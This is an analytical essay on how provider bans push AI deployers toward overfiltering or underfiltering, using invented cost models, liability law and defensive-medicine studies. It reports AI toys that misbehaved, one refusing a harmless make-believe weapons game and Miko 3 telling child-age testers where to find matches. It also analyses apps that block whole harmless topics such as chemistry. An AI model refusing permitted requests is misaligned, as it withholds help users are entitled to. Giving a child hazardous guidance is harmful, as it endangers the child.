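In its March report, PIRG found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as using leading AI models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Sellers said at least five used Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to put its AI in products for minors. If those claims were true, the companies were breaking Google's rule, however good their filters were. Some sellers may have named a well-known model without using it.

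### Why some deployers filter too much and others too little

An average can hide both overfiltering and underfiltering. If five of ten homework apps refuse to explain the danger of mixing bleach with ammonia and the other five give instructions for a nerve agent, the group might look moderately strict, even though every app is making a serious mistake.

One type of product can also err in both directions. With the child's age set to five, Curio's toy Grok refused to let a Norse warrior carry weapons in a game of make-believe, which seems overcautious. At the same age setting, Miko 3 told PIRG's testers to look for matches "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace". These two toys were the stricter ones in the tests.

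The view that deployers fear losing access probably best fits established companies that depend on one provider and earn steady revenue from harmless uses, such as the airline with a customer-service bot or a homework app sold to schools. The opposing view better fits new companies with few assets, companies that can switch models quickly, and companies whose customers want something the policy restricts. A storytelling game that relies on one provider belongs partly to both groups, because its players want dark plots and its owners can't risk a ban.

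Some deployers may underfilter because they don't understand the risk. Williams and colleagues note that firms which modify a model may lack the information they need to identify its dangers. In August 2025, three months before PIRG's report, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. FoloToy may not have known this or tested for it. A heavier penalty would help only if it led such a company to test its product properly, but the company might find it cheaper to add a list of forbidden words.

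No one has counted how many deployers belong in each group, and the findings of consumer organizations can't be used to estimate this because they look for products that fail. But if the division is roughly right, making every ban harsher would least affect companies that can return under another name or switch providers, and most affect those that already block too much.

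## When penalties produce too much caution and when too little

We can use a simple decision model to see when fear of a ban makes a deployer too strict and when it leaves the deployer too lax. The model compares the loss from refusing a harmless request with the expected loss from answering one that breaks the provider's rules.

### One deployer and one request

Suppose a request reaches the homework app's filter, and the owner has to answer or block it. Four quantities matter:

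- *p* is the probability that the request violates the usage policy.
- *v* is the app's loss if it blocks a harmless request.
- *q* is the probability that answering a violating request triggers a ban.
- *F* is the app's loss from a ban.

Blocking costs the app (1 − *p*)*v* on average, because it loses *v* only if the request was harmless. Answering costs it *pqF*. The app therefore blocks when *pqF* > (1 − *p*)*v*, which rearranges to

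*p* > *v*/(*v* + *qF*).

The earlier test for overfiltering gives a different cutoff for society as a whole. If *u* is the total benefit of answering a harmless request and *h* the harm from answering a violating one, blocking does more good than harm only when

*p* > *u*/(*u* + *h*).

The app overfilters if its cutoff is lower than this social cutoff, and underfilters if its cutoff is higher. Its cutoff is lower when *qF*/*h* > *v*/*u*, that is, when its expected penalty is a larger fraction of the harm than its gain is of the benefit.

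In an invented example, a ban costs the app $500,000, or ten months' revenue. For every 1,000 students the app wrongly refuses, one cancels a $10 subscription, so *v* is $0.01. A harmless answer is worth $0.05 in total, and a violating one does $1 of harm.

If one violating answer in 100,000 triggers a ban, the expected penalty *qF* is $5, and the app blocks any request with more than a 0.2% chance of violating the policy. The social cutoff is 4.8%. If one asker in 200 would misuse the answer to a question, answering it costs the app 2.5 cents in expected penalties, while blocking it costs about 1 cent, so the app blocks it. Each block prevents half a cent of expected harm but loses about 5 cents of benefit.

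If only one violating answer in 100 million triggers a ban, the expected penalty falls to half a cent and the app's cutoff rises to 67%. The app then underfilters, answering many requests that are more likely than not to break the rules. The two cutoffs match when *q* is about 1 in 2.5 million.

If the app answered 100 violating requests a day, these probabilities would mean a ban about every three years in the strict case and about every 2,700 years in the lax one. Real deployers can't easily tell how close they are to either case, because OpenAI's limits aren't public.

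### Mistaken penalties and topic bans

So far the provider has punished only real violations. But a harmless question that scores high can count against the app too. Let *r* be the probability that answering a harmless request triggers a ban. Answering now costs *pqF* + (1 − *p*)*rF*, and as long as *rF* is less than *v*, the app blocks when

*p* > (*v* − *rF*)/(*v* − *rF* + *qF*).

As *rF* approaches *v*, the cutoff falls to zero. Once *rF* exceeds *v*, the app saves money by blocking even requests it knows are harmless. With *v* at $0.01 and *F* at $500,000, the threshold for *r* is 1 in 50 million. For an app that answers 10,000 harmless requests a day, this threshold is about one mistaken ban every 14 years.

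The app would not block everything, since it would lose all its subscribers. But the risk of a mistaken flag varies by subject, because chemistry questions sometimes look dangerous and algebra questions almost never do. Suppose *r* is 1 in 20 million for chemistry and close to zero elsewhere, and students ask 200 harmless chemistry questions a day. Over a year, answering them costs the app an expected $1,825 in mistaken bans, while blocking them costs $730. The owner therefore blocks chemistry questions, although the answers would have been worth $3,650.

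This comparison leaves out what students would lose if a ban took the app away, and that loss could justify some caution. In the example, though, answering is still better even if society loses as much from the ban as the owner does.

The owner could protect the account while blocking far fewer questions by knowing which ones the provider's classifier would flag. If the classifier would flag one of the 200 daily chemistry questions, a filter that copied it exactly would block one question instead of all 200. A filter that detected malice perfectly would not prevent mistaken bans, because it would let through every harmless question, including the one the classifier flags.

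The same is true when mistaken bans are rarer. If *r* for chemistry is 1 in 100 million, the expected loss from answering is $365 a year. A filter that blocks 5% of the questions at random saves $18 of that a year but loses $36 to cancellations. A filter that blocks the same share but catches 80% of the questions the classifier would flag saves $292 and loses the same $36.

It is hard to predict what the classifier will block, however. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) treat a provider's filtering service as a black box that computes a risk score and withholds any text above a fixed threshold. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells its own filters. They warn that such services can flag harmless medical and legal discussions because these superficially resemble harmful ones. A deployer that can't see the score or the threshold has to leave a margin for error,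 and the simplest way is to ban the topic.

A filter aimed at the provider's classifier may also prevent very little harm. If the classifier would have stopped a dangerous answer anyway, the deployer's filter only keeps the request off the deployer's record. If the provider and the model already stop nine in ten harmful answers, the harm left for the app to prevent falls from $1 to $0.10 per violating request, and the social cutoff rises from 4.8% to 33%. The app's cutoff stays at 0.2%, because OpenAI's sequence also counts the stopped requests.

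### Changing the assumptions

In the model, each violating answer carries a separate risk of a penalty, but OpenAI sends a warning first and acts on repeated high scores. Suppose a provider bans any app with ten or more flagged requests in a week, and flags arrive independently at random. For an app that averages two flags a week, one additional flagged request raises the chance of a ban by about 0.02 percentage points, an expected loss of $95. For an app that averages eight, it raises the chance by about 12 percentage points, an expected loss of $62,000. The same owner might therefore be careless for months and then, after a warning, block everything that looks risky.

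Losing users also changes the result. If one in 20 students who were wrongly refused cancelled, *v* would be $0.50 and the app would block only above 9.1%, which is too lax. The app's loss can be larger than the social value of the answer, because a student who moves to a rival may lose very little.

Some students will instead cancel because the app refuses to help them cheat. If blocking a violating request loses the app *w* on average, the cutoff becomes *v*/(*v* + *qF* − *w*), and the app never blocks once *w* exceeds *qF*. If one in ten refused cheaters cancels a $10 subscription, *w* is $1. This raises the cutoff only to 0.25% when the expected penalty is $5, but when the expected penalty is half a cent, the app blocks nothing.

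A harmful answer can also cost a deployer money without a ban, as may have happened to the toymaker FoloToy through bad publicity. Spier and Van Loo, in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, note that courts and legislatures granted platforms legal immunity partly on the theory that market pressure would make them police bad actors. In the invented example, market pressure would work only if each violating answer cost the app about 20 cents in lost business.

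Risk aversion makes deployers stricter. Suppose the owner's total wealth, including the app, is $600,000, and the owner minds each halving of it equally. The owner would then mind losing $500,000 as much as a risk-neutral person would mind losing about $1.08 million. The cutoff for blocking falls to a 0.09% chance of misuse, so the owner would block a question that only one asker in 1,000 would misuse.

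Having a second provider has the opposite effect. If the app could switch models within three days, a ban might cost it $5,000 in revenue and $5,000 in programming. The cutoff would rise from 0.2% to 9.1%, and the app would block requests it knew were harmless only if mistaken bans became 50 times as common, at 1 in a million.

| Invented case | *v* | *qF* | App blocks above | Compared with the social cutoff of 4.8% |
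|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.01 | $5 | 0.2% | Too strict |
| Ban after 1 violating answer in 100 million | $0.01 | $0.005 | 67% | Too lax |
| One in 20 wrongly refused users cancels | $0.50 | $5 | 9.1% | Too lax |
| Risk-averse owner | $0.01 | $10.75 | 0.09% | Too strict |
| Second provider ready in three days | $0.01 | $0.10 | 9.1% | Too lax |

### Rules that nobody can predict exactly

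A real deployer has to guess *q* and *r*. Firms face a similar problem under laws that require "reasonable" care, since they don't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Craswell and Calfee analysed how this uncertainty affects compliance in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). The mathematics below comes from their 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*.

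*Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry (Schwartz, 1998), gives the example of a driver for whom slowing down would cost $4 in lost time and reduce the expected harm to others by $6. The driver ought to slow down. But if a court would hold the driver liable only half the time, slowing down saves the driver just $3 in expected damages, less than the $4 cost, so the driver keeps speeding.

Uncertainty also gives the driver a reason to go too slowly. A court might mistakenly find a driver who was going at the ideal speed careless, and order them to pay for the whole accident. Driving more slowly than that reduces the chance of having to pay anything.

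Calfee and Craswell put both effects into one expression. Let *x* be how risky the firm's behaviour is, *B*(*x*) the firm's benefit, *L*(*x*) the expected harm to others and *G*(*x*) the probability that a court finds the firm liable. If a liable firm pays for all the harm, its expected payoff is *B*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)*L*(*x*). At the socially best level of risk, *x*\*, a little more risk adds as much benefit as harm, so *B*′(*x*\*) = *L*′(*x*\*). The slope of the firm's payoff at that point is

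[1 − *G*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *G*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

The firm gains by taking more risk than it should if the result is positive, and by being too careful if it is negative. The term before the minus sign comes from the chance of escaping liability, and the term after it comes from the chance that extra caution will avoid liability altogether. Schwartz concludes that firms will usually be too careful unless courts' views vary a great deal. Calfee and Craswell show that this can happen even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too harsh.

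Two other legal scholars, Kahan and Grady, object that courts often charge a careless person only for the extra harm the carelessness caused. Schwartz gives the example of a cricket ground where a ten-foot fence is ideal but courts mistakenly demand eleven feet. If the owner of a ten-foot fence must pay only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot still costs more than it saves, so the owner builds the ideal fence. Calfee and Craswell agree that under this rule uncertainty leads only to too little care, rather than too much.

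If the provider bans the homework app, the app loses the same amount whether its traffic barely crossed the provider's threshold or went far beyond it, whereas damages for the extra harm would grow with that harm. The closest equivalent in Calfee and Craswell's analysis is a fixed fine, *K*. A firm facing such a fine is too careful when *K* is larger than *L*′(*x*\*)/*G*′(*x*\*), the harm from a little more risk divided by the resulting rise in the chance of punishment.

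Suppose one more borderline answer does an expected $2 of harm and raises the chance of a $500,000 ban by 1 in 100,000. That answer costs the deployer an expected $5, so the deployer will be too careful even if it receives the whole benefit of answering. If the answer raises the chance by only 1 in a million, the expected cost is 50 cents and the deployer will be too careless. The incentive to filter depends on how much caution changes the chance of a ban, not on how high that chance is. If an app has a 20% chance of a ban whatever it does, the threat of a ban gives it no reason to filter.

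Vague enforcement can make deployers too cautious or not cautious enough. An owner who believes the app is just below the provider's threshold can greatly improve the odds of avoiding a penalty by blocking a few more requests, and will probably overfilter. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, a few extra blocks make little difference to those odds, and the owner may not bother adding them.

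A common remedy for weak detection is to raise the penalty as the chance of punishment falls. Calfee and Craswell show that this can produce too much caution when extra caution also lowers the chance of punishment. The judgment-proof problem may also make a large enough penalty impossible. In the lax version of the homework example, a ban would have to cost the app's owner $20 million to make the app's cutoff match society's, but the app earns only $600,000 a year, so the owner could not lose that much.

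Mistaken penalties can even encourage violations when a deployer is choosing its business model rather than how strictly to filter. Schwartz describes a separate group of models in which a person either complies or does not, and punishing the innocent makes compliance less worthwhile. Suppose an essay-writing app has a 3% yearly chance of a ban if it helps students cheat and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If a ban would cost the owner $500,000, refusing to help cheaters reduces expected losses by $10,000 a year. If mistakes raise the compliant app's risk to 2.5%, the reduction is only $2,500, and an owner who could earn an extra $5,000 a year from cheaters would start serving them.

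A deployer's complaint about vague rules is weak evidence of overfiltering, because deployers may complain even when the rules hardly affect their filters. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a firm might change its compliance only slightly, in either direction, when uncertainty increases, but will still suffer from the higher chance of a regulator's disapproval. This helps explain why large companies sometimes accept a less favourable rule if it is clear.

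All of this remains theory. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that the lack of evidence about courts' errors, and about how people respond to them, greatly limited the practical value of the analysis. The same problem applies to AI deployers, because an outsider would need to know both how often a provider's classifier makes mistakes and how often deployers think it does.

### Gatekeepers who don't share the benefit

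Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm receives the full benefit of its own behaviour. A deployer usually doesn't, since most of the value of an answer goes to the user. Lawyers study this problem as *gatekeeper liability*. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) describes this as making businesses such as law firms, investment banks and accountants liable for their corporate clients' wrongs. A recognised flaw is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. A deployer does the same if it designs its filter to avoid triggering the provider's classifier rather than to prevent harm.

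Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, gives the example of a website that posts photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, but 10% of them infringe copyright, and each of those causes harm of 1,000. The owner can use either of two filters, which each cost 20 per photograph. The accurate filter catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no legal ones. The aggressive filter catches 60% of the infringing photographs but also removes 10% of the legal ones.

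If the owner runs the site on their own computer and pays for all the harm, the net value per photograph is 120 with the accurate filter, 110 with the aggressive one, and 100 with no filter. The owner chooses the accurate filter, which is also best for society.

Now suppose the owner rents space from a hosting company for a fixed fee, and the law makes the host pay for the harm. The host loses nothing when it removes a legal picture, which gives it the incentive behind collateral censorship. Its costs are 70 with the accurate filter, 60 with the aggressive one and 100 with none, so it chooses the aggressive filter.

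Hamdani points out that a host on a fixed fee will remove a doubtful picture to avoid even a small penalty, as long as the customer stays, so reducing the penalty would not solve the problem. In the cutoff model, *v* is zero for such a host, so the cutoff is zero for any positive penalty. Hamdani suggests that a smaller penalty could work if the host received a share of the site's income, as auction sites do. Hamdani calculates that with a 10% share, a penalty of no more than 200 would lead the host to choose the accurate filter.

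That calculation leaves out the option of using neither filter. With a penalty of 200, a host that removes nothing earns 20 in fees and pays an expected 20 in penalties, so it breaks even. With either filter, it would lose 11. No penalty in this example makes the host choose the accurate filter. It prefers no filter when the penalty is below about 383 and the aggressive filter when it is higher, because it pays the full cost of filtering but receives only a tenth of the benefit of accuracy. Harsher bans could similarly move a deployer straight from no filter to a crude list of forbidden words.

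In principle, the customer could pay the host to switch from the aggressive filter to the accurate one, since the switch gains the customer 20 per photograph and costs the host only 10. But customers often can't tell what a filter is doing. Hamdani reports that Microsoft's Hotmail blocked some outgoing emails for several months before users learned that the blocking was deliberate.

Competition may also do little to limit overfiltering. In Hamdani's example, a strict web host's customers might not move to a lax one, because they doubt its promises or care more about price and speed. A reputation for leniency would also attract wrongdoers and raise the lax host's legal costs. For an AI deployer, such users could raise *p* and bring more warnings from the provider.

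Universities had particularly little to fear from competition, because students don't choose a college for its internet policy. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale over students' use of Napster, a music-sharing service, and Yale quickly blocked it. Hamdani cites a survey from that September in which 34% of 50 universities had done the same. After press attention grew, universities refused further requests to block Napster, citing censorship and academic freedom. Publicity gave them a reason not to block it that the risk of losing students had not. A company that sells a homework app to schools, rather than to students, might respond in the same way.

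A host has less reason to overfilter if courts require only a set level of monitoring and the host knows that level. Hamdani cites Craswell and Calfee to argue that uncertainty about the level leads to overfiltering again, and adds that a host will overfilter more than the site's owner would, because the host ignores the value of what it removes. The same reasoning suggests that a vague usage policy will make a deployer that charges a flat monthly fee stricter than one that charges for each answer.

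Penalties may also change who the customers are. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeepers will raise prices to cover their liability, which may drive away only law-abiding clients. Suppose 2% of the homework app's requests violate the policy, and a higher price drives away a quarter of its honest users but none of the others. The share of violations rises to about 2.6%, which gives the app more reason to filter strictly. Hamdani also argues that liability encourages gatekeepers to monitor clients, which could offset some of this damage.

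### When a larger penalty reverses the effect

The models above assume that the provider's technology is fixed. But if the provider loses sales because its customers fear a penalty, it may improve the system, and the customers may then become less cautious.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies this possibility in medicine. In 2024 the US government barred doctors and hospitals that receive federal funds from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. In the paper's model, a doctor chooses between two treatments and can consult an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation for one of those patients faces a liability cost, *ℓ*. The company that makes the tool earns a fee each time the doctor uses it.

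The doctor consults the tool only when unsure which treatment is right. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy for disadvantaged patients, *b* the benefit of the right treatment, and *k* the patient's cost of using the tool minus the doctor's reward for using it. For a doctor who weighs their own money and the patient's welfare equally, the share of disadvantaged patients for whom the doctor uses the tool is

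2*a* − 1 − [2(1 − *a*)*ℓ* + 2*k*]/*b*.

If the tool's accuracy is fixed, more liability always reduces this share. But liability also makes the doctor's demand more sensitive to accuracy, so the company has more reason to improve the tool for disadvantaged patients. If liability rises far enough, the company prefers to build a tool equally accurate for both groups, which removes this form of liability in the model.

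An invented example shows the reversal. Suppose *b* is 1, *k* is 0.05, and the two groups are the same size. Development costs are such that, without liability, the company builds a tool that is 90% accurate for advantaged patients and 70% accurate for disadvantaged ones, and the doctor uses it for 30% of disadvantaged patients. If liability rises to about 0.12 and the company leaves the tool unchanged, that share falls to 23%. With the company's improvements, accuracy for disadvantaged patients rises to 72% and use falls only to 28%. At about that level of liability, the company switches to a tool that is 77% accurate for everyone, which raises use for disadvantaged patients to 43% but makes the tool less accurate for advantaged patients.

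For some fees, use starts to rise again even before the company switches designs. According to Luan and colleagues' formulas, this happens when accuracy for disadvantaged patients reaches 75%. But more use isn't always better. Luan and colleagues compare the doctor's use of the tool with that of a doctor who cares only about the patient. They find that, because the doctor earns money from each use, rising liability can under certain conditions take the doctor from overusing the tool to underusing it and then back to overusing it.

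AI providers could respond in a similar way. If deployers blocked whole topics for fear of mistaken bans, the provider would lose fees and might improve its classifier, reducing *r*. Deployers could then safely answer more questions. But the doctor in the model knows how accurate the tool is, while a deployer can't directly observe how often the provider's classifier flags harmless requests. If a provider halved those mistakes without the homework app's owner knowing, the owner might keep blocking chemistry questions.

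## How much defensive medicine malpractice liability causes

How strongly people respond to the threat of a penalty is an empirical question. The best measurements come from American medicine. States have often changed their malpractice laws over the past forty years, so researchers can compare how doctors treated patients before and after each change. Nearly all doctors in risky specialties report that fear of lawsuits affects their work, but researchers who looked at what doctors did have mostly found smaller effects, and sometimes effects in the opposite direction.

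### What doctors report

In 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including obstetrics, neurosurgery and emergency medicine. According to HealthDay's *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care*, 93% said they had practised defensive medicine. They described both assurance, such as ordering tests and referring patients to other doctors, and avoidance. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) reports that some doctors avoided patients with complex medical problems.

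The 93% is the share of doctors who reported practising defensive medicine, not the share of medical decisions that were defensive. If every doctor in the survey had ordered one needless scan per 100 patients for fear of a lawsuit, all of them could truthfully have reported practising defensive medicine, even though that fear had not changed the care of the other 99% of patients.

The timing may also have raised the figure. The state's largest malpractice insurer charged general surgeons $33,684 for a standard policy in 2000 and $72,518 in 2003, and several insurers had left the market. These premiums may have made doctors more fearful than usual, and doctors who wanted lawmakers to limit lawsuits had reason to stress the problem.

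Even doctors who report their motives sincerely may not know what they would do if nobody could sue. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a Cato Institute paper by Paik, Black and Hyman, lists other reasons for ordering a test, including payment for it, the patient's wishes, local custom and a desire to be thorough. A doctor with several of these reasons may sincerely mention lawsuits but still order the test if the risk of being sued disappeared. Self-reports can also understate defensive medicine, since a habit that began from fear of lawsuits may come to feel like ordinary good practice.

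Doctors can have both defensive and other motives for the same care, so any total for defensive medicine depends heavily on how it is defined. The review *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that 2.9% of the cost of hospital inpatient care is purely defensive and another 10.1% is partly defensive. Including the partly defensive care more than quadruples the total.

*Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* compares the annual costs of elderly patients whose doctors were more and less afraid of malpractice claims. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The researchers measured fear with an index built from five questions in a 2008 national survey of doctors. They estimated that defensive medicine made up 8% to 20% of costs. The 20% estimate uses a baseline in which doctors have no malpractice concerns at all. But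 anxious doctors may also order more care for other reasons, such as a dislike of uncertainty, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those reasons from the effect of fearing lawsuits.

Doctors' fear of liability may not closely track the law either. Carrier and colleagues found that defensive practice was associated with doctors' perceptions of their risk but not with whether their state limited damages, according to MDedge's *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps*. Studies of legal changes may therefore underestimate the importance of fear, because a state can change its law without making doctors less afraid. An AI deployer might similarly respond more to a frightening story about one banned company than to a provider's record of bans.

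### Heart patients and limits on damages

The most prominent malpractice reform is a cap on *non-economic damages*, which limits what a patient can recover for pain and suffering. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared states that had adopted caps or other direct limits on liability with states that had not. The limits reduced medical spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

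If spending fell and patients did no worse, the care they no longer received was probably not worth its cost. Kessler reports in *The Medical Liability System* that the extra treatment of heart attacks under higher liability cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. Before statistical adjustment, hospital spending on heart attack patients grew 23.8% between 1984 and 1990 in states without direct limits on liability, and 16.6% in states that adopted such limits between 1985 and 1987.

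States that limit damages might differ from other states in ways that also affect medical spending. Kessler and McClellan checked for this by looking at laws that shortened the deadline for suing. These laws should hardly matter for elderly heart patients, whose injuries are immediately apparent, and they had no significant effect on spending or health.

Paik, Black and Hyman later re-examined the 1980s caps. With control variables like Kessler and McClellan's, they found a similar drop in spending, but the drop shrank to near zero when they added more controls. Medicare's rules for paying hospitals were also new in the mid-1980s, which makes it harder to attribute changes in hospital spending to malpractice law.

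They also studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Medicare's hospital spending per patient did not change significantly there, but its spending on services directed by physicians rose by 4% to 5%. In national records of malpractice payments from 1992 to 2012, fewer paid claims also predicted higher spending on physicians' services.

Doctors may have become more willing to accept risky patients and perform risky procedures once they had less to fear from lawsuits. Lawsuits may also have been discouraging some procedures that paid well. Paik, Black and Hyman could not choose between these explanations because they did not examine which services increased and their data covered only Medicare. If doctors had been avoiding risky patients and procedures, the increase would still be evidence of defensive medicine, even though Kessler and McClellan found the opposite result.

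Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms. They conclude that caps on non-economic damages usually reduce doctors' malpractice risk and the use of some services, such as heart-artery procedures, without clear harm to patients. The evidence on diagnostic tests is mixed, even though needless testing is the best-known form of defensive medicine. Li and colleagues found that caps reduced X-ray orders from office visits, while Moghtaderi and colleagues found that caps increased Medicare spending on imaging.

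Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that a finding of "no effect" can mean either that a law changed nothing important or that the estimate was too imprecise to detect a change.

### When fear of lawsuits reduces treatment

Childbirth gives the clearest reason to expect that liability can either increase or reduce the use of a procedure. A doctor might perform a caesarean section to avoid a lawsuit over a difficult natural birth, but the operation carries its own risks, and a patient can sue over those too.

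Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, model a doctor who weighs the benefits of each delivery method, including the fee, against the expected liability from mistakes. In easy or very difficult births the right choice is obvious, so liability affects the choice only in borderline cases. Its effect in those cases depends on which method is more likely to produce a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a borderline birth has a 3% chance of a costly error with a caesarean and a 2% chance without one. If each error costs the doctor $50,000, the caesarean adds $500 in expected liability. A doctor who earns $300 more for a caesarean, and is otherwise indifferent, will choose the natural birth. If a cap reduces the cost of an error to $20,000, the caesarean adds only $200, and the same doctor will perform it.

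Fees for caesareans were about twice as high as those for normal deliveries, so Currie and MacLeod expected damage caps to increase the number of caesareans. They expected a decrease from reforms that limit *joint and several liability*, the rule that lets a patient collect all the damages from any one of several defendants. Limiting that rule makes it harder to make the hospital pay for a doctor's mistakes, which gives the doctor more reason to be careful.

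US birth records from 1989 to 2001 matched both predictions. Caps on non-economic damages increased the probability of a caesarean by about 5%, and reforms of joint and several liability reduced it by about 7%. Preventable complications rose by 6% after caps and fell by 13% after joint and several liability reforms. Complications that a doctor could not have prevented, such as breech birth, did not change, nor did the share of newborns with poor health scores.

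The finding about caps is less certain than the one about joint liability. States often had several reforms in force at once, and the estimate for caps was quite different when Currie and MacLeod analysed each reform separately. Later researchers have not settled the matter. Courtemanche and Garuccio's review of obstetric procedures counts ten findings that malpractice reforms reduced the more intensive procedures, ten that they increased them and 30 that they had no detectable effect.

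If Currie and MacLeod are right, lawsuits both made doctors do less and prevented harm. A threatened penalty can correct an existing incentive to do too much. In the same way, a provider's threat of a ban might counteract an essay-writing app's incentive to make money from students who cheat.

### Emergency departments in three states

Caps still leave doctors open to lawsuits, so a small response might only mean that the caps did not change much. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina went further between 2003 and 2005 by requiring patients who sued over emergency care to prove *gross negligence*, meaning that the doctor consciously disregarded the need for reasonable care while knowing that serious injury was likely. In most states, patients need to show only that the doctor failed to take reasonable care.

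*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared care in these states with care in neighbouring states, before and after the change. It used 3.8 million Medicare records from 1,166 emergency departments between 1997 and 2011, and measured CT and MRI use, hospital admissions and the average charge per visit for each of the three states.

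Eight of the nine results showed no reduction. The exception was a 3.6% fall in charges in Georgia (95% confidence interval, 0.9% to 6.2%). One reduction among nine results could be due to chance. The interval's width also suggests that the study could have missed a reduction of 1% or 2% elsewhere.

Waxman, who is also an emergency doctor, said in RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce 'Defensive Medicine'* (2014) that "the path of least resistance still may favor resource-intensive care". Emergency doctors often know little about a patient and have a scanner nearby, which makes it easy to order a scan even when they don't fear a lawsuit. The result does not show that fear never influenced them. Doctors trained to order scans defensively might keep doing so after the law changes, and some may not have believed the new law protected them. Medicare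 patients are also mostly elderly, and doctors may see a stronger medical reason to scan them than to scan younger adults.

### Military patients who could not sue

The closest thing to a full test comes from patients who could not sue. Under a US rule called the *Feres doctrine*, active-duty service members treated at a military hospital could not sue the doctor or the government for negligent care. Retirees and service members' families could sue over care at the same hospital, and so could anyone the military sent to a civilian hospital, including active-duty members.

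Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) uses these differences to estimate how liability affects care. The data covered inpatients in the US Military Health System from 2003 to 2013. The system then had nearly 12 million beneficiaries, and the main sample contained about 2.5 million hospital stays.

#### How the comparison worked

Frakes and Gruber compared service members with their families and military hospitals with civilian ones, and combined the two comparisons because either alone would be misleading. Service members tend to be healthier than their families, and military hospitals may treat all their patients differently than civilian hospitals do.

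Suppose that civilian hospitals spend an average of $10,000 per patient on both service members and their family members, while military hospitals spend $9,500 on a family member and $9,000 on a service member. Family members can sue in both places, so their $500 difference reflects how military hospitals work in general. The difference for service members is $1,000, so the remaining $500, or 5%, could be the effect of immunity from lawsuits.

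Patients' choices could still distort this result. If service members with complicated illnesses tended to choose civilian hospitals, immunity would appear to reduce care even if it had no effect. Frakes and Gruber addressed this by studying 15 military hospitals that closed or became clinics during the period, mostly under a national programme of base closures. These changes moved some nearby patients to civilian hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health, and the service members among them gained the right to sue.

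#### What changed

Both methods showed that immunity reduced total inpatient care by about 5%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. The drop in testing fits doctors' own accounts better than the emergency-department results do.

Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, using deaths and readmissions among other measures. This is weaker than evidence of no harm, because fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days. Even a 10% increase in deaths would have meant only about one more death per 2,000 patients.

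The 5% is also a rough estimate. In the study's online appendix, Frakes and Gruber report estimates of roughly 2% to 4% for conditions whose treatment patients could not easily postpone. When they added children and people over 60 to the sample, the estimates ranged from about 4% to 13%, depending on the method.

When a military hospital closed, nearby patients became 23% less likely to use any military hospital. Among service members, about 13 in 100 moved out of military hospitals. Yet the intensity of service members' care rose by about 3% to 4% relative to that of patients who could always sue. If only the 13 who moved had received more care, and each had received 5% more, the average would have risen by less than 1%. Either immunity changed care by far more than 5% for the people who moved, or the closures also affected service members' care in some other way.

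Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". In an interview published as *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on US health spending. Their results support both claims, at least for these patients.

#### Whether the result applies elsewhere

Military doctors are more likely than other American doctors to earn a salary. A civilian doctor who earns a fee for each test might respond more strongly to liability, because both the fee and the fear of being sued encourage testing, or less strongly, because the doctor would have ordered the test for the fee anyway. NBER notes that service members are also in good health, and that it is unclear whether healthy patients receive more defensive care or less.

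The 5% figure could also be too low because doctors may carry habits from one patient to the next. A military doctor who treats a service member in the morning and a retiree in the afternoon may not change methods between them. If immunity made such doctors less defensive with all their patients, the difference between the two groups would be smaller than the full effect of removing lawsuits.

In a second study of the same health system, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) found the opposite effect, with immunity increasing caesareans by about 4%. Many of the women gave birth more than once during the period, so Frakes and Gruber could compare births to the same mother under different rules. They found no evidence that immunity changed patients' health, but some of those estimates were imprecise.

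The increase is consistent with Currie and MacLeod's argument that fear of lawsuits can discourage doctors from operating. Gruber explained in MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* that doctors may treat patients less when they worry that their own actions will cause harm. The 5% reduction across inpatient care is therefore an average that can include extra tests for some patients and missed procedures for others.

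### Higher standards, fewer doctors and recent correlations

Most malpractice reforms make lawsuits less costly or harder to win. Frakes has also studied changes in the legal standard of care for doctors. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Jena (2016) found fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications after standards rose in areas where care had been poor, but no detectable change in areas with better care.

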